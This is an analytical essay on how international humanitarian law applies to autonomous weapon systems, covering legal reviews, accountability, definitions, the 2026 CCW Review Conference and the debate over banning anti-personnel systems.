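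Suppose the original system mistook 1 per cent of civilian trucks for targets, and after the update it also mistakes half of the trucks carrying tyres. If one truck in twenty carries tyres, the overall error rate rises to about 3.5 per cent, and the conditions that the reviewers set for farmland may no longer be safe. A full review after every update could take too long during fighting. A common proposal is for lawyers to do smaller reviews in the field. Engineers could, for instance, run each new version through a fixed set of tests and withdraw it if its error rate exceeded the reviewers' limit.

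Much of the evidence needed for a weapon's legal review belongs to private companies. Goussac and Liivoja note that trade secrets, military classification and fear of liability may keep test data from the reviewers, who may also lack the expertise to interpret it. The state still has a legal duty to do the review.

### "Essential but insufficient"

Despite these problems, Goussac and Liivoja call legal reviews essential. Article 36 binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel are not parties, though both conduct reviews as a matter of policy. Goussac and Liivoja argue that Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it, also supports a duty to review. In their view, a state that fields military AI without checking whether it can be used lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations.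 This reading is sensible, but Common Article 1 is less detailed than Article 36, and a government could reply that its testing and training were reasonable steps too.

They also value reviews as a way to build confidence between states, because no international body verifies military AI as inspectors do for nuclear and chemical weapons. A government can explain when and how it reviews weapons without revealing the results. Australia has held three expert meetings to encourage this, two in Sydney and one in Geneva in March 2025. At the Geneva meeting, government experts described their national practice, according to Damian Copeland and Liivoja's *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, 2025). Such openness can show outsiders that a state takes the process seriously, but not that its lawyers reached the right answer about a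 particular drone.

Goussac and Liivoja think that even a perfect review would have a more basic limit, because reviewers can only apply existing law. They cannot decide how much human involvement the law should require or which uses of AI states should rule out. One country's reviewers also cannot settle a disputed rule for other countries. If two states disagree about whether a class of objects can be a "specific military objective", they could review the same weapon in the same way and reach opposite conclusions.

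Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision, agrees that national reviews alone are not enough. It wants a specific legal obligation to ensure human control, so that reviewers could check weapons against that obligation.

### Who answers for civilian deaths?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law relies so heavily on human decisions and intent that it cannot hold anyone accountable when weapons attack without human input. On this view, the idea of a soldier making a deliberate choice is quickly becoming an "obsolete legal fiction". Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites the drone swarm near Bakhmut and a July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia in which a Russian drone steered by an Nvidia chip killed three civilians.

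Neither incident clearly shows a gap in the law. The people known to have died near Bakhmut were combatants, whom the other side may normally attack. In Zaporizhzhia, much depends on what the people who launched the drone knew and intended. If they sent it to hit civilians, they committed a war crime regardless of the chip. If they sent it at a military target and the software chose something else, investigators would need to know how the software had performed before. Russia presumably holds that evidence, but investigators would have much the same trouble getting evidence about an ordinary missile.

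The wider objection is more serious, though it combines three questions: whether anyone broke IHL, whether the state is responsible, and whether a court can convict an individual.

A commander who skips a feasible check on a target breaches IHL's duty of precautions, even without meaning to harm civilians. The state is then responsible for what its forces did, whether or not anyone is convicted, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires it to pay compensation where the case demands. Pacholska argues that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility. The state is usually not liable for an accident if nobody breached a rule.

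Criminal guilt normally requires more than a breach of the law. For most war crimes, prosecutors at the International Criminal Court must prove intent and knowledge. For a disproportionate attack, they must show that the attacker knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, but not mere carelessness, in cases of attacks on civilians. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that international criminal law has largely assumed human agents capable of intent, knowledge and control.

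Under the doctrine of command responsibility, courts punish superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The doctrine is poorly suited to autonomous weapons because a machine cannot commit a crime. As Imura observes, it is also unclear whether the responsible commander would be the one who launched the system, the one who assigned it to the unit, or the one who brought it into service.

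The armed-vehicle system shows how the answers can differ. Suppose it kills several farmers in their trucks, and the state is a party to Additional Protocol I. The likely results are:

| What went wrong | Breach of IHL? | Is the state responsible? | Is anyone guilty of a war crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander knew it would attack farmers and sent it anyway | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The commander carelessly overlooked the reviewers' ban on using it in farmland | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
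| The state never reviewed it, and the commander reasonably trusted it | Yes, by the state | Yes | Probably not |
| It had a fault that careful testing could not have revealed | Probably not | Probably not | No |

Liivoja and colleagues explain who has to comply with IHL, and their account fits well with state responsibility, but it does not solve the problem of individual guilt. In their example of the misfiring artillery round, they accept that civilians sometimes die without anyone being to blame. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is concerned that autonomous weapons could make such deaths much more common.

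Frequent errors soon become foreseeable. A commander who knows that a system has attacked several farm trucks cannot claim that the next such attack was unforeseeable. But somebody has to discover the errors and report them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is particularly worried about weapons that operate where nobody is watching. In those places, the commander may never learn that a weapon hit a farmer. Some people have proposed keeping a detailed log of the weapon's actions, but this would help only if investigators could recover and read it.

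Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls for enforceable duties on states that deploy unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that develop them. Company liability could give victims someone to sue when no individual has committed a crime. It could also make reviews harder, since Goussac and Liivoja list fear of liability among the reasons states struggle to get information from industry. Governments that adopted company liability would probably also need to require manufacturers to disclose their test data.

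## Does Liivoja favour a ban or regulation?

Liivoja's arguments from 2015 to 2021 lean towards regulating AWS rather than banning them, and his later papers are mostly about how to write and apply the rules.

Liivoja suggested to the University of Melbourne's student magazine, Farrago (2015), that any ban would be ineffective because nobody can control the underlying technology. He pointed out that people could already buy components for chemical and biological weapons on the open market, and asked why autonomous weapons should be any different.

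That comparison can also support a ban. Almost every state has joined the treaty against chemical weapons, even though industry uses many of the ingredients. The treaty has not prevented every chemical attack, but states have destroyed the stockpiles they declared. A ban on AWS could change what armies buy and train with, even if it could not keep parts away from a determined armed group. It would be harder to police, though, because a software update might make a remotely piloted drone autonomous overnight, whereas inspectors can test a shell for nerve agent.

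In 2020 Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues set out the existing law without taking a position on a ban. In 2026 Liivoja and Goussac observed that legal reviews cannot settle whether states should rule out particular uses of AI. In his 2026 paper on predictability, Liivoja advises drafters of any future instrument to specify what "predictability" requires, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog. This does not show that he wants a new treaty, because someone who opposed one could give the same advice. He commented on the 2026 negotiations in two posts on the law blog Opinio Juris, "Crunch time for the discussion about autonomous weapons" (27 August) and "Words (don't come easy)" (5 October).

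### A "lopsided" debate

In *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems*, Jevglevskaja and Liivoja summarise a book chapter they published in 2021. They call the GGE's debate lopsided because its reports discuss the risks of AWS in detail and barely mention the benefits. The risks include unlawful harm to civilians and combatants, hacking, and a greater readiness to use force. The benefits might include better accuracy in some settings and munitions that destroy themselves. In 2019 the GGE went no further than asking states to consider how the technology could help in "upholding compliance" with the law.

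Jevglevskaja and Liivoja think the subject has become ideological. Many people see any discussion of the benefits of AWS as a way to legitimise them and obstruct a ban.

Their complaint was still partly justified in 2026. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, Kmentt (2026) made Austria's case for negotiations to a meeting of Asian and Pacific governments. The ambassador warned of an arms race, unintended escalation and the spread of cheap weapons to armed groups, but did not mention any way AWS might spare civilians. However, a speech in favour of negotiations is not meant to be impartial, and governments that want to buy AWS have their own reasons to advertise the benefits.

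Jevglevskaja and Liivoja point out that people have defended other weapons on humanitarian grounds. Some argued that chemical weapons were more humane than the alternatives because they killed or permanently injured a relatively low proportion of their victims. Others argued that cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over an area, were particularly efficient against certain targets, and that banning them would lead to "more suffering and less discrimination".

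These examples show that the argument is old, but not that the defenders were right. States went on to ban chemical weapons, and more than 100 have banned cluster munitions. But the cluster munitions treaty gives Jevglevskaja and Liivoja some support, because its drafters treated a form of automatic targeting as a safeguard. The treaty exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten small bombs if each bomb can detect and attack a single target and has self-destruct and self-deactivation features.

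Campaigners prefer to cite the early ban on blinding lasers. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja reply that early evidence of lasers' battlefield effects allowed reliable predictions about widespread use. They argue that if AWS are a future category of weapon, people can discuss only possible harms.

This reply was more convincing in 2021. Castellanos-Jankiewicz has since described deaths from autonomous drones near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia. These incidents do not show that such drones kill civilians more often than piloted ones. Showing that would require error rates for both. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja's distinction still has some merit, because a blinding laser does much the same damage to an eye anywhere, while the harm from an AWS depends heavily on where people use it.

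### Could the law require an autonomous weapon?

Jevglevskaja and Liivoja's boldest claim is that the humanitarian benefits of an AWS might sometimes make using it "legally or ethically obligatory". They do not name a legal rule in the summary, but the obvious candidate is the duty in Article 57 to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher parked between houses and expects a guided bomb to kill six civilians. An autonomous munition that recognises the launcher, and breaks off its attack if people come near, would probably kill one. If both weapons are available and equally likely to destroy the launcher, Jevglevskaja and Liivoja are right that the commander has to use the autonomous one.

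Such cases may be uncommon, because the duty covers only feasible choices. A commander who has no such munition does not have to wait for one, and Article 57 does not oblige a state to buy any. A commander with only two might reasonably save them for targets in more crowded places.

A remotely piloted drone might also be expected to kill only one civilian, and Article 57 would then give no reason to prefer the autonomous munition. Autonomy would provide a reason only if it protected civilians in a way that a remote pilot could not, for example when jamming cuts the drone's radio link.

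The estimate of one death also needs good evidence from similar surroundings, because the law can hardly oblige a commander to use a weapon whose effects are too uncertain for a lawful attack. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja's claim is therefore most plausible for simple tasks in familiar conditions, but it could apply more widely as armies collect better evidence.

Even then, the claim does not show that states should reject a ban. Commanders can choose only among lawful weapons, so a treaty ban would remove AWS from the options that Article 57 requires them to compare. The claim does show that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths, and states would have to weigh that risk against their reasons for adopting one.

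### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon?

Jevglevskaja and Liivoja also blame the lack of progress on disagreement about what counts as an AWS. In 2018 China described AWS as systems that could learn and expand their abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations". Others counted missiles that find their own targets after launch, which armies have had for decades. A ban based on China's description would have affected few weapons, if any, but the broader description could have led to many warships being disarmed.

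The GGE agreed on a characterisation in the report it adopted on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the report concluded three years of work on a set of elements for an instrument, but the type of instrument was left undecided. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!, calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the characterisation a mixed success.

The report describes a lethal AWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), instead referred to a "functionally integrated combination".

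Sari uses the example of a military weather station to explain why this change matters. The station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. The station would not be part of the weapon under the older wording, but it might be under the new wording because the two operate together. The GGE's chair said that both versions meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this.

The problem is greater in a network where a drone finds a target, a computer elsewhere analyses the image and a missile from a third place strikes the target. The components may change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say beforehand what belongs to the weapon. Sari adds that the word "capable" might cover sensors that merely could contribute to an attack, and that states might then have to include them in legal reviews.

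This poses a difficulty for Liivoja and colleagues' approach, which depends on the user's foresight. A commander may know the missile well but not know which sensor will select its target in a particular attack.

The word "lethal" is also a problem. In the University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems*, Liivoja's research group prefers the term AWS and notes that people who add "lethal" generally do not explain what they mean. The GGE has now tied the word to loss of life, which appears to exclude systems that could only blind or injure. Aegis probably falls within the GGE's characterisation, because it can shoot down crewed aircraft as well as missiles. Since few governments want to ban Aegis, the characterisation works better as a description of the subject than as a list of what to prohibit.

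### Banning some and regulating the rest

Under the two-tier proposal, states would prohibit some AWS and regulate the rest. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists several options that delegations have presented, including prohibition and regulation on the basis of IHL, a non-binding instrument, and no further legal measures.

States disagree about how broad the prohibited tier should be. A ban on only those weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL would mostly confirm existing law, and Liivoja and colleagues' arguments would give little reason to oppose it. A wider ban would also cover some weapons that people can use lawfully today.

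The ICRC (2026) proposed a wider ban in a working paper for the GGE's final session. It recommended prohibiting AWS designed or used to target humans directly and limiting other AWS to military objectives "by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a farmhouse becomes one only when soldiers use it or for some similar reason. The proposal would change the result in some cases but not others:

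| Attack | Existing law, on Liivoja and colleagues' approach | ICRC's two proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| A warship's system shoots down missiles far from civilian traffic | Probably lawful | Not ruled out |
| An AWS attacks tanks in an area without civilians | Probably lawful | Not ruled out |
| An AWS attacks a farmhouse that troops use as a headquarters | Depends on what the commander can foresee | Prohibited |
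| An AWS attacks infantry in a remote trench | Possibly lawful, if it can recognise surrender | Prohibited |

Liivoja's account of existing law is not enough to determine whether states should adopt the ICRC's rules for the farmhouse and the trench. He and his co-authors show that an attack might be lawful now, but states often ban things that are lawful.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

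The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the GGE's work. ABC News reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on new rules before the meeting. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week. But the CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision.

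*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. The original plan was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some wanted the instrument mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law and to add new rules only "where necessary".

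At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called on states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3.30 a.m. the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". The final text kept the 2028 deadline but left open whether the instrument would be binding.

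Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it negatively. Supporters of a two-tier treaty have more reason to be disappointed, because the deleted words described what they wanted. The mandate does not rule out prohibitions, but their supporters will have to persuade Russia and the United States again.

On Liivoja's view of the problem, an instrument that codified existing law could still be useful. It could list what commanders need: tests, limits on area and running time, or means of stopping an attack. But it would do little for people who want to prohibit attacks that comply with IHL.

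Løvold thinks states that are serious about the issue will now have to work outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly is one alternative, since every UN member can take part and no single state has a veto. Austria and ten other countries introduced the Assembly's first resolution on AWS in 2023. A treaty that began there could bind the states that joined, but Russia and the United States could stay out, as they have with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

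Before the conference, Kmentt had also argued that the GGE, by focusing on IHL, left out wider effects on peace, proliferation and human rights. Liivoja's arguments about lawful attacks do not address this concern. An army might use all its AWS lawfully and still start a war by accident, or create a market that supplies armed groups. His 2015 doubts about controlling the technology are more relevant, but they concern whether a ban would work rather than whether the danger is real.

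### A ban that does not depend on compliance

Twelve days after the conference, the ICRC blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called for a specific prohibition on anti-personnel AWS (systems that target people). UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed", as quoted in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*.

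A person can hold this view without believing that AWS break the law. If a machine never mistook a civilian for a soldier and always recognised surrender, IHL would generally let it kill enemy soldiers who were asleep or running away, as it lets human soldiers do. But a human soldier who sees a frightened teenager through a rifle sight can decide that this death would achieve nothing, and hold fire. The machine would attack anyone who matched its target profile, without any human having considered whether that particular person should die.

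The natural reply is that artillery crews rarely see the people they kill either. Liivoja and colleagues could add that a commander decides to launch the AWS, so a person still decides to use force. That is a good answer to the claim that machines bear responsibility for killing, but it is less satisfying if the commander does not know who will die, where, or on which day.

The moral objection is therefore stronger against an AWS that searches a valley for a week than against one that someone sends to attack a single trench in the next five minutes, which is much like firing a shell at the trench. A ban on all anti-personnel AWS would prohibit both. That would make the rule easier to apply, but some of the prohibited attacks would be hard to distinguish morally from ordinary artillery fire.

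Supporters also have to explain why the ban should cover only AWS that target people. If an AWS attacks a tank, the tank's crew may die without anyone having considered them individually. The distinction has a practical precedent, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. But they did so largely because of the harm to civilians, so the precedent does not explain why a tank crew would have a weaker moral claim than a soldier on foot.

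Jevglevskaja and Liivoja insist that "some form of balancing must take place" between risks and benefits. This answers campaigners who say that AWS will harm more civilians, because that claim depends on a comparison, but not someone who thinks that delegating the choice of victim to a machine is wrong whatever the benefits. IHL already contains rules that allow no balancing. For example, soldiers may not kill prisoners even if guarding them will lead to other deaths.

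But an absolute rule can lead to more civilian deaths. In Wood's example of the command centre, the armed drone would kill fewer civilians than the guided bomb. The drone selects people as targets, so a ban on anti-personnel AWS would prohibit it. If no piloted drone or ground force could do the job, the commander would have no less harmful option and so could lawfully drop the bomb.
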